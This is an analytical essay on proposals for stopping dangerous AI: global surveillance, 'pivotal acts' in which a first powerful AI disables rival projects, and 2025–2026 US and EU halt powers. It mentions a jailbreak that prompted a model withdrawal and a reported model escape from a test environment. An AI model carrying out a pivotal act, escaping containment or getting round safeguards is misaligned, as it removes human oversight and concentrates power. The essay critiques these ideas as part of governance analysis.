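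Bostrom's case for watching individuals is mostly about biology. AI appears mainly as the software that would interpret video from the freedom tags, though he also lists it among technologies that might one day give states strong reasons to do something devastating. In a note, he mentions the race to superintelligence, in which a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. He classifies that race as Type 2a, for which the remedy is global governance. An enforceable agreement among the few governments and companies in the race would fit his analysis much better than freedom tags would.

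This would change if people could build a superintelligence at home, since the danger would then be Type 1. Some writers on AI have already borrowed Bostrom's surveillance idea. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists research questions for a world in which an American national project has won the AI race. One is what the least intervention in other countries is that would keep the world stable. The paper gives AI-enabled surveillance as an example of such intervention and cites Bostrom. But Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to approach the hypothesis mainly through AI, and Bostrom's text supports him.

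Bostrom's later work does not call for a long halt either. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to the abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), it is often best to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

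### How many people want mass destruction?

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would try to destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Critics doubt that so many are both willing and able. Most terrorists have aims that require the world to survive, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and probably less competent. Some terrible attacks already look feasible but hardly ever happen, so either they are harder than they look, the attackers are inept, or ordinary policing works better than we think.

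This objection is reassuring about today's weapons but less so about Type 1 vulnerabilities, in which attacks require little skill by definition. It works best against easy nukes, where hundreds of people would have to act independently to devastate civilization, but a handful would be enough with a pathogen that could kill billions.

Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argues that oppression increases the number of would-be destroyers. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If surveillance moved a society towards totalitarian rule, it might radicalize more people, and the government would respond with more surveillance. He would rather invest in deradicalization.

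The mechanism is plausible, but we can't learn from a novel how large the effect is. Bostrom's reasoning about numbers also implies that radicalizing or deradicalizing people would change the risk only slightly. In the example with 1,000 attackers, radicalizing another 1,000 would raise the chance of devastation only from 50% to 55%, and deradicalizing half of the original 1,000 would lower it by as little.

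### Could defenses keep up?

Other critics think better defenses could make the surveillance unnecessary. Cheap vaccines, good masks or stronger immune systems might protect people from an engineered pandemic without anyone watching them. Nielsen points out that the danger of a technology depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with firefighters and fire-resistant materials. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that civilization is extremely unlikely to develop a technology that makes its own end nearly inevitable. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life but now has doubts.

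Bostrom's definitions rule out part of this objection. A pathogen that vaccines could stop in time would not make devastation extremely likely, so it would not be a Type 1 technology. This makes his claim about surveillance harder to refute but less informative. He does not estimate how likely a Type 1 technology is, which is the important question.

Defenders do have one serious disadvantage, since an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once, while defenders must invent a vaccine and get it to billions of people. But far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, and they have far more money. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little protection because whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. He suggests that taxing dangerous technologies might help.

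Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies and their connections before anyone develops them, much like the technology tree in a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches. A rough map would help decide which fields need oversight, but a precise one could also help attackers. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, for example, a precise map would show everyone how to build the bomb.

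### False alarms

Nobody has built a system like the freedom tag, so its error rates are unknown. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning an attack, and that the system catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in 10,000. These rates would be remarkably good for a test of what people intend to do, but the system would still flag about 800,000 innocent people along with 990 of those planning an attack.

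Attackers found: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

Innocent people accused: 8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 800,000

Innocent people accused per attacker found: 800,000 ÷ 990 ≈ 808

Anyone the system flags would therefore have about a 0.12% chance of being an attacker. Bostrom predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This system would flag about eight times that many innocent people for every attacker. That number would fall in proportion to the system's error rate.

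| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number accused | Accused per attacker found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | about 800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | about 80 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | about 8 |
| 1 in 8 million | 1,000 | about 1 |

The ratio also depends on how many attackers there are. Bostrom's figure of one in a million implies 8,000 attackers, in which case the original system would accuse about 100 innocent people for each attacker it found. If attackers are much rarer, as the critics argue, a larger share of the accused would be innocent.

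In Bostrom's description, a flag usually leads to a question from an officer, not to prison. If officers cleared 99% of the innocent people and never let an attacker go, about eight innocent people would remain per attacker. That would be a big improvement, but more than 99.8% of the officers' alarms would be false, and people tend to stop paying attention when almost every alarm is false. The example also assumes that the system judges each person once. If it judged everyone every day with the same error rate, it would produce 800,000 false accusations a day.

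The system would also miss ten attackers. If the number needed for devastation is as uncertain as in the earlier example, reducing 1,000 attackers to ten would lower the chance of devastation from 50% to about 17%. But if one attacker is enough, the ten are nearly as dangerous as the thousand. For a 99% chance of catching all 1,000, the system could miss only about one attacker in 100,000. Making it that sensitive would almost certainly lead to more false accusations.

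### The risk of lasting totalitarian rule

Bostrom acknowledges that a global surveillance system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life. He adds that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, the government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

The economist Bryan Caplan had raised this worry years earlier. In an excerpt on Econlib (2005), he argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if its next leaders stay loyal to the system. As long as freer countries exist, the state must either expose those people to outside influences that discourage them or fall behind its rivals. A world government would not face this choice, because it would have no rivals. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at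 least a thousand more. He feared that exaggerated predictions of doom might become the excuse for creating one. He also admitted to a lot of guesswork, and told readers that anyone who feared for their future because of his chapter was taking him too seriously.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, considers Caplan's 5% forecast much too high, because most long-lasting regimes would not be truly perpetual. But Caplan was forecasting totalitarian rule that lasts a thousand years or more, not forever, so the disagreement is partly about different outcomes. 80,000 Hours still thinks any long-lasting totalitarian rule would be worth great effort to avoid, but it is unsure whether the safety that surveillance might bring is worth the danger to political freedom.

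AI could remove the weakness that Caplan identified. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could use AI to store and copy its values, and so no longer depend on human supporters whose loyalty might waver. The constitution of a world government might then last for an extremely long time. Phones and encrypted messages help dissidents organize today, but they would not protect anyone from the freedom tag, which could record everything people typed.

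Bostrom thinks some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a Type 1 technology appears, and that surveillance would then lower the chance of devastation from 50% to 17%. Surveillance would reduce the overall risk of devastation by about 3.3 percentage points. If it raised the risk of an equally bad and lasting tyranny by more than that, it would do more harm than good. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, and a government that wanted surveillance for other reasons could easily choose figures that supported it.

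Better design might reduce the danger. Nielsen thinks Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical East German. He is surprised by how little harm technology companies and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals with such information. He wants researchers to look for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have today. Bostrom suggests that a system could require permission from several independent bodies before it operates, and could show each official only the information they need. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but they would also slow the response to a threat that gave only a few hours of warning. In an emergency, the government would be under great pressure to bypass the independent bodies, and it might not restore their powers afterwards.

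## Pivotal acts: using a first powerful AI to stop all others

Airstrikes, treaties and global surveillance all depend on governments. For years MIRI doubted that governments would act in time, and it put more hope in a pivotal act by whichever project first built a safe, powerful AI. Such an act could give one private team power over the world without authorization from any treaty, court or election.

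### What counts as a pivotal act

A pivotal act is one that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later", according to *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI reliably do what its developers intend). In practice, a pivotal act is an action that settles whether humanity survives superintelligence, or drastically improves its chances.

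Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace appears. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that ends in disaster. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. An improvement of one percentage point would be very welcome but too small to count. Curing cancer would not count either, because it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

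The definition of a pivotal act doesn't require force. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would do about 190 years of thinking in a week, so the copies would no longer have to rush to solve alignment, though they might still fail.

"Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes as well as good events, but by late 2021 researchers had narrowed it to good events. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* dates the term's spread to 2020 and to a series of conversations MIRI released in 2021, based on one person's memory. Most people picked up the term from context without reading the definition. That may be why many now take it to mean an AI developer forcibly shutting down all the others, which is the version people argue about.

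### The argument in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky argued for such an act in "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons for pessimism published in June 2022. He expects the ability to destroy the world to spread quickly because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. By his estimate, five other projects will have a system that could kill everyone about two years after the leading project does. If all the leading developers held back, they would only delay this, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

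Suppose one careful project makes its AI safe. Giving the system only modest tasks would be cautious, but it would not protect anyone from a careless rival. Yudkowsky's usual example of such a rival is Facebook's AI laboratory, which he imagines destroying the world six months later. The careful project therefore has to use its lead to stop everyone else.

He also argues that only a dangerous system could do this. Nobody has found a "pivotal weak act", a task that a harmless AI could perform and that would still stop all other projects. If such a task existed, people could probably do it now without waiting for better AI. So the project must rely on a system that could kill everyone, and must make it safe on the first try.

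Yudkowsky sets a low standard for that safety. He would prefer better odds, but he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks nearly all of the difficulty is in leaving any survivors. Accepting those odds is reasonable if everyone will otherwise die. For someone who puts the chance of that at 10%, the same gamble could easily be worse than doing nothing, and a small team would be taking it on behalf of everyone else.

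The argument also assumes that safe AI can't protect the world in a less drastic way. Some researchers hope that well-behaved systems can provide a good defense by doing many ordinary jobs, such as improving computer security and helping governments enforce agreements. Byrnes (2022) doubts this in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* He argues that attackers may have the advantage, and that people may not trust even a good AI with enough power to protect them. The options he thinks might work are all extreme, including forcibly preventing all such AI and relying on friendly AI that people can't correct or switch off.

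### Why Yudkowsky talks about burning GPUs

The standard example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs". An AI would design tiny machines that spread across the Earth, find the chips used for AI and melt them. The machines would then stop anyone from networking more than one GPU again. This limit is much stricter than the one in MIRI's later draft treaty, which would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

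Yudkowsky calls the GPU-burning example unrealistic because the machines would have to operate safely in a very complicated environment, and he thinks a project could find something easier to align. He uses it because he believes that all known pivotal acts lie outside the range of ideas people are willing to discuss. When someone is outraged, he can truthfully answer that he doesn't advocate burning GPUs and is only illustrating roughly how much power a project would need. He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking whether a method would work on a system strong enough to shut down every GPU in the world, and he finds that many clever proposals fail.

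It conveys the scale of the task well, but it's an awkward way to start a public discussion, because a reader who misses the disclaimer will think he wants to destroy other people's property.

The act in this example would also need a follow-up, because developers would start building new GPUs the next day, as Dai (2025) points out in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Chip designers might learn what the machines looked for and disguise their products, and ordinary processors can do some of the same work. In Yudkowsky's version, the machines deal with rebuilding by staying to enforce a ban, which makes the "act" the start of a permanent regime.

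### Critch's case against the plan

Andrew Critch, another researcher who thinks AI could cause extinction, argued against pivotal acts in two essays in 2022. He accepts that if one group builds safe AI and the world lets other groups continue, somebody will probably build an AI that kills everyone, but he denies that the first group therefore has to stop the others itself.

Critch thinks the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A lab that intended to hack its competitors or destroy their hardware would frighten them, and staff who left would tell others about the plan. Competitors would fear that the lab might destroy the world by mistake, so they would hurry to carry out a pivotal act of their own, leaving everyone less time to work on safety.

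The lab would also have to hire people willing to violate property laws and national borders. Its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether one of them would take a copy of the AI and use it against the company for the greater good. If the team built a powerful system, the team would be under pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could interfere.

Critch's alternative is for AI companies to persuade outsiders with evidence. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has an AI that could carry out a pivotal act. It could demonstrate them to influential people who had thought them impossible, and those people could help bring in regulation. Critch does want humanity to have some way of destroying hardware by force in an emergency, such as when a dangerous AI has escaped onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan it.

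In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) describes an "AI immune system" that many institutions could build together. The internet would become far more secure, and a network of devices would emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one lab imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. Critch expects the process to be hard to coordinate but safer, because it would change the world gradually and alarm fewer people.

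He agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no weak pivotal acts, and considers this a reason not to let any single group attempt one.

The best historical evidence on how much planning a pivotal act would speed up the race comes from MIRI, which in its early years hoped to build a world-changing "Friendly AI". Dai argues that this predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join in. One reader replied that DeepMind's founders probably expected MIRI to build nothing powerful, and that Yudkowsky's talks and introductions had more influence than MIRI's plan. The reader's account seems more likely. It suggests that drawing attention to superintelligence can speed up the race, but it also makes MIRI's history weak evidence of how companies would react to a rival they believed could disable them.

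### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky responded to the second essay by asking what "way more secure" meant, who would run the world dictatorship that monitored every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary", and that Critch's proposal might sound less scary only because it was vaguer.

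This criticism of the immune system is largely right. If a detector in the United States picked up a rogue AI in China, someone would have to decide whether to attack Chinese equipment. A reader who knew about computer security thought a pulse device without a nuclear warhead would still need explosives, and asked how often the system would fire at the wrong target. Another reader feared that a rogue AI would hack the detectors or shield its computers. Dividing the system among many institutions would make it harder for any one of them to abuse it, but would do little to reassure a country that had refused to take part.

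Critch had asked readers to set aside whether the immune system would be good enough, because he was comparing ways to create it. Yudkowsky did not respond to that comparison, or to the argument that planning a pivotal act makes rivals more reckless. His own proposal was also vague. Dai says burning GPUs was never the task Yudkowsky had in mind, and that the real one was secret. Outsiders can't judge whether a secret plan is less scary than Critch's.

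A defender of pivotal acts replied with a better argument, that "safer" can mean two things. A slow, shared process may be less likely to cause a disaster itself but more likely to let someone else cause one. The defender compared such a process to American regulators' blocking of COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm.

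This makes time the main issue. If a careful project is only a few months ahead, it will have too little time to negotiate with dozens of governments once its AI is ready. The short lead is also a problem for a pivotal act, because the team would have only those months to make an extremely dangerous system safe. Governments could begin a pivotal process years earlier, before anyone had such a system.

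Some evidence suggests that Critch was right about outsiders. MIRI (2024) reports that ChatGPT's release led to much more discussion of extinction, and that the public and policymakers responded to the arguments better than it had expected. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher and often a critic of Yudkowsky, agrees with him that even a world convinced of the risk might well respond in a totally unproductive way.

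Critch has the stronger case about who should act, but Yudkowsky is right that stopping every dangerous project would take a great deal of force, whoever did it.

### Who would control the AI afterward?

MIRI (2017) described the route it thought most likely to end well. Humanity would eventually need a stable period to decide what kind of future it wants. Before that, someone would have to end the "acute risk period", in which AI might cause a catastrophe at any time. MIRI expected this to require a "minimal aligned AGI", a safe system with only the abilities needed for the job. The project that built it would need tight security, a large lead and "trustworthy command".

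MIRI said that no existing project met its conditions and promised to explain them further. The article does not say who would decide whether the commanders were trustworthy, or how anyone could remove them.

Some readers mistook this scenario for MIRI's own plan, and people still disagree about how far MIRI meant to carry out such a plan itself. Dai first wrote that MIRI had wanted to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world", then softened the wording after others objected. One objector saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever builds a powerful AI to use it to prevent a catastrophe. That difference matters more for judging MIRI's motives than it does to the people who would live with the result.

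Making the AI minimal has a political drawback, because it leaves power with whoever gives the AI orders. MIRI had earlier hoped for a "sovereign" AI that would pursue humanity's interests on its own judgment, but it later favored a limited system that carries out assigned tasks, which should be easier to make safe.

In an online discussion, someone asked Yudkowsky whether a major government would be backing the project, arguing that otherwise the nearest authorities would surely arrest the team and use its AI for their own purposes. Yudkowsky replied that machines able to find and melt every GPU farm could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. He admitted he did not see how anyone could realistically get into this position. The most likely route he could imagine was for Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to set up a secret team or make an emergency pact with Singapore.

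The reply might solve the problem of arrest, but only by making the team stronger than the police, the army and every foreign government. Nobody could then force the team to give up power. A weaker team would probably lose its AI to some government, which might be no more trustworthy than the team.

A team that sincerely intended to step down might still rule for as long as a power-hungry one. Yudkowsky describes AI development as suspended "pending an unlock", and the team would decide when to unlock it. As long as alignment remained unsolved, its members would have an honest reason to stay in charge, since giving up control could let the danger return. The team would also face no pressure from foreign rivals, which was Caplan's worry about a world government.

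A project could try to prevent this by building an AI that worked only for a fixed period, or one that needed approval from several governments. Outsiders would have to check that these limits were real, but a secretive team in a hurry would have good reasons to keep them out.

Dai doubts that a small team could ever be confident enough to use its system. Cryptographers have published proofs that a code was secure, which the whole research community could check, and years later someone has found a false assumption. Alignment is harder and less well understood. Dai therefore argues that only a reckless team would ever use its AI.

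The danger grows if several teams accept the case for pivotal acts. Suppose five teams each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their system is safe. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one team goes ahead with an unsafe system is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

One of Dai's readers answered that the act should go ahead if someone really had solved alignment, had checked the solution repeatedly, and had found "a sane and moral process to work out governance". Dai asked whether anyone had written such a process down. The reader did not offer one, but maintained that concerns about trust and concentrated power, though very serious, might not be enough to rule out acting.

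Another reader thought an international project would have most of the same faults. It too might overlook hidden dangers, and some of its staff would probably end up in a position to seize power. That is a real problem for proposals to build superintelligence through a joint project. Such a project may still be better than a private company, because partner governments would have at least some chance to watch each other.

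### A gentler version in 2025

In 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, a campaigner for public awareness of AI risk tried to rescue the idea of a pivotal act. Some people were again arguing that superintelligence might need little computing power and arrive suddenly. If so, a treaty that tracks chips would help little, and much would depend on the first system.

The campaigner objected that burning GPUs would not stop people from making more. Whoever burned them would have to suppress humanity forever, and the campaigner saw that suppression as the main part of the plan. In the alternative, which the campaigner called a "gentle foom", an aligned superintelligence would demonstrate its abilities without harming anyone, explain the danger, show that regulation could work and then switch itself off. People would then decide for themselves what to do.

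This plan is much more attractive because it leaves nobody in charge of the world. But it requires a team to solve alignment first and then give up the most valuable machine ever built. The demonstration would show every rival that superintelligence was possible, which might speed up the race. The AI would also have to inform people without manipulating them, although it could probably persuade them of almost anything. If governments then failed to agree on regulation, the world would face the same problem with less time to solve it.

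### How MIRI came to favor a treaty

By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had concluded that the research program they began in 2017 had largely failed. According to its 2024 update, MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in a solution that used aligned AI, because an international halt seemed so obviously difficult to enforce. It changed its mind because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because its warnings to the public had gone better than expected. It still thought policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than any other plan it knew.

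MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the organization's top priority. The next month, Duleba's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) gave the objective as convincing major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. The draft treaty followed in 2025.

The treaty keeps much of the reasoning of "AGI Ruin", since it is meant to stop hardware and software progress everywhere. MIRI's 2024 update says that Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time gained by a halt to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could work on alignment.

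Some people still call an international ban a pivotal act, and it fits Arbital's definition. In Critch's terms it would be a pivotal process, because many governments would carry it out.

MIRI has also come to treat concentrated power as a danger in itself, and it cites that danger in defending the draft treaty. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an interview with MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discusses the same danger.

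However, MIRI said in 2024 that it had changed course for practical reasons, because a technical solution had become less likely and a political one more likely. It did not say that it would be wrong for a small group to impose its will on the world, and one critic has complained that MIRI never publicly called its early hope of doing so a mistake. If an AI company believed it had solved alignment before the treaty was signed, the 2022 argument would still imply that it should act alone.

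## Government-ordered halts and emergency powers in 2025 and 2026

MIRI turned from pivotal acts to an international ban partly because governments had become more willing to listen. Since then, the US government has forced a company to withdraw its two most advanced models, and members of Congress have written several bills that would let officials block models. Most of these powers apply to a model's release or use. The most ambitious demand, a prohibition on superintelligence, is still only a one-sentence petition.

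### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, released the Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the supporters, and the Center for AI Safety counts five Nobel laureates among them. One signatory said in Asia Times that they wanted a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

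The ban would end only if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public accepted it. The public could still refuse after scientists had agreed, perhaps because people feared for their jobs or their freedom. This gives ordinary people more say than MIRI's draft treaty, under which the American and Chinese governments would decide. But the statement doesn't specify who would measure the consensus or which countries' publics would count, so it isn't clear whether the ban would end if most Americans approved and most Indians objected.

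The scientific condition is also hard to meet, because researchers could not test a superintelligence while the ban lasted. MIRI's conditions for ending its halt have the same problem. The vagueness probably helped attract signatures, since Bannon and Hinton might well disagree about inspections and penalties.

### How the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the White House began preparing an executive order on such models. According to Lawfare, the White House canceled a signing ceremony in May a few hours before it was due to start, after tech leaders objected. Trump signed a weaker version on June 2. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and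 to design a process through which developers could volunteer their unreleased models for review. The order expressly states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

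American export controls cover giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as well as sending it abroad, which helps explain how the order could cover Anthropic's own staff. The Biden administration had already written a rule on exporting model weights. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it forbade sending the most powerful models' weights to countries such as China and required strict security for storing them elsewhere. The June order went further by stopping people from using the models at all.

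The government's stated reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Amazon had apparently discovered the jailbreak, and that officials thought it could give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. One official told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government strengthened its own defenses. The models returned on July 1, after 19 days, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

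The order had some advantages as a way to buy time. It took effect immediately, hurt nobody physically, and was easy to reverse. But it cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and it came after the release, when some people might already have used the jailbreak. It would have been much less useful against a superintelligence that escaped during training.

### Does the United States now license AI models?

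On June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested the limited release. The administration approved a general release in July.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Lawfare's October analysis also calls the result a licensing system in practice. It would be a weak defense for the administration to say that its order rules out licensing and that OpenAI agreed to the request, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a rival that refused one. Two cases in a month are not enough to show that every future model will need approval, but a developer would be unwise to assume that its own won't.

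The system also lacks most of what makes licensing fair. A drug company knows roughly what evidence it must provide and can challenge a refusal in court. The administration reportedly finished its framework for AI models in early August but did not publish it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export-control law, exempts decisions under it from the usual judicial review of agency actions, though a company could still challenge an order as unconstitutional.

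This secrecy makes it hard to distinguish a safety measure from a political punishment. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor, perhaps a company in which his family had invested. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

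Other critics object that the official process is too weak. An article in Just Security praises the plan for a government test that could show when a model has become dangerous, but argues that the administration undermined it by making review voluntary. The two criticisms are compatible, because a binding law with a published test would give officials more power over dangerous models and less freedom to single out a particular company.

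### What the proposed laws would allow

By December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. The table compares the first two with two narrower American proposals and with the European Union's AI Act, which is already in force.

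| Law or proposal | What triggers a halt | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A model seems unacceptably dangerous before release, or poses a "serious and immediate danger" | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | No special trigger, since every advanced model needs approval before release | The new regulator |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An AI system could cause catastrophic harm | The Homeland Security Department, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence |
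| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A judge in Washington, DC |
| EU AI Act | A provider breaks its obligations, or an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk | The European Commission |

The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, is the most ambitious of these bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use matters because a company could lose control of a model it had never released. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to effectively ban fully automated AI research.

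The SAFE AI Act's timing is a serious weakness. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in early 2027, companies would not face the new standards until the second half of 2028. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. For over a year, the government could stop a model without having the testing system meant to guide that decision.

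The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before every release, so it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing an emergency. It would rely on independent organizations to check models, whereas the SAFE AI Act would have the government test them itself. Independent checkers may be easier to hire quickly, but they might be lenient with companies that pay them.

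Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. The bill would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). This is sensible, since an order to stop is useless if nobody knows how to carry it out. But a shutdown works only while the developer still controls the computers that run the model.

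### How much evidence should a halt require?

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) gives the bill's threshold as 50 deaths or severe injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The threat would also have to be imminent, which could exclude even the human extinction that some people expect AI to cause. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people a year after its release. The expected death toll would be 80 million, but a judge might reasonably find that the threat was not imminent and allow the release.

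Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The June order supports this, since the Commerce Department didn't have to persuade a judge. Anthropic had an obvious interest in preventing another such order, though that doesn't make its concern about arbitrary power wrong. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the bill after the criticism.

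California officials recommended in November that the state have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap AI systems' self-improvement. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that identifying an "emergency" or a "serious and immediate danger" takes judgment rather than measurement. Whoever holds the power would have to interpret these vague terms under great pressure, probably with poor information.

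Lawmakers could set a low threshold for a short halt and a much higher one for extending it. For example, an official could stop a model for a week on credible evidence of danger but need a judge's approval to extend the halt. Officials could then act without proof of catastrophe, and a mistaken halt would do less damage. This would work best for dangers that investigators can examine in a week, such as a jailbreak, and less well for hidden goals that might take years to understand.

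### Appeals and end dates

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement promises due process but gives no appeal procedure or time limit for an emergency order. Without a time limit, a wrongly blocked company might lose most of its market before it won in court. If the order expired automatically, the government would have to justify renewing it.

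Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. The law sets no standard expiry date for a restriction.

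These powers protect European customers better than they prevent extinction, because an American company could keep training a model it was not allowed to sell in Europe. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers also argue the law's research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models.

A ban on building data centers has the clearest end date. A video published with Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) describes a one-year ban on AI construction under New York's governor, Kathy Hochul. Officials can enforce such a ban without evaluating any model, because construction is easy to see. But existing chips would keep running and developers could build in another state, so the ban would do little by itself to stop superintelligence.

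States may keep the power to set stricter rules than the federal government. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws, but the three main bills of December would leave stronger state laws in place. A developer might then have to satisfy several governments, any of which could delay a release. This protects the public if the federal regulator is weak, but it also gives officials in each state a chance to abuse their power.

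Companies voluntarily stopped some work in 2026. For example, OpenAI paused training of its strongest models from September 20 to October 1, and Anthropic later delayed some of its work for six weeks. Each company could decide for itself when to resume.

### Planning for an emergency

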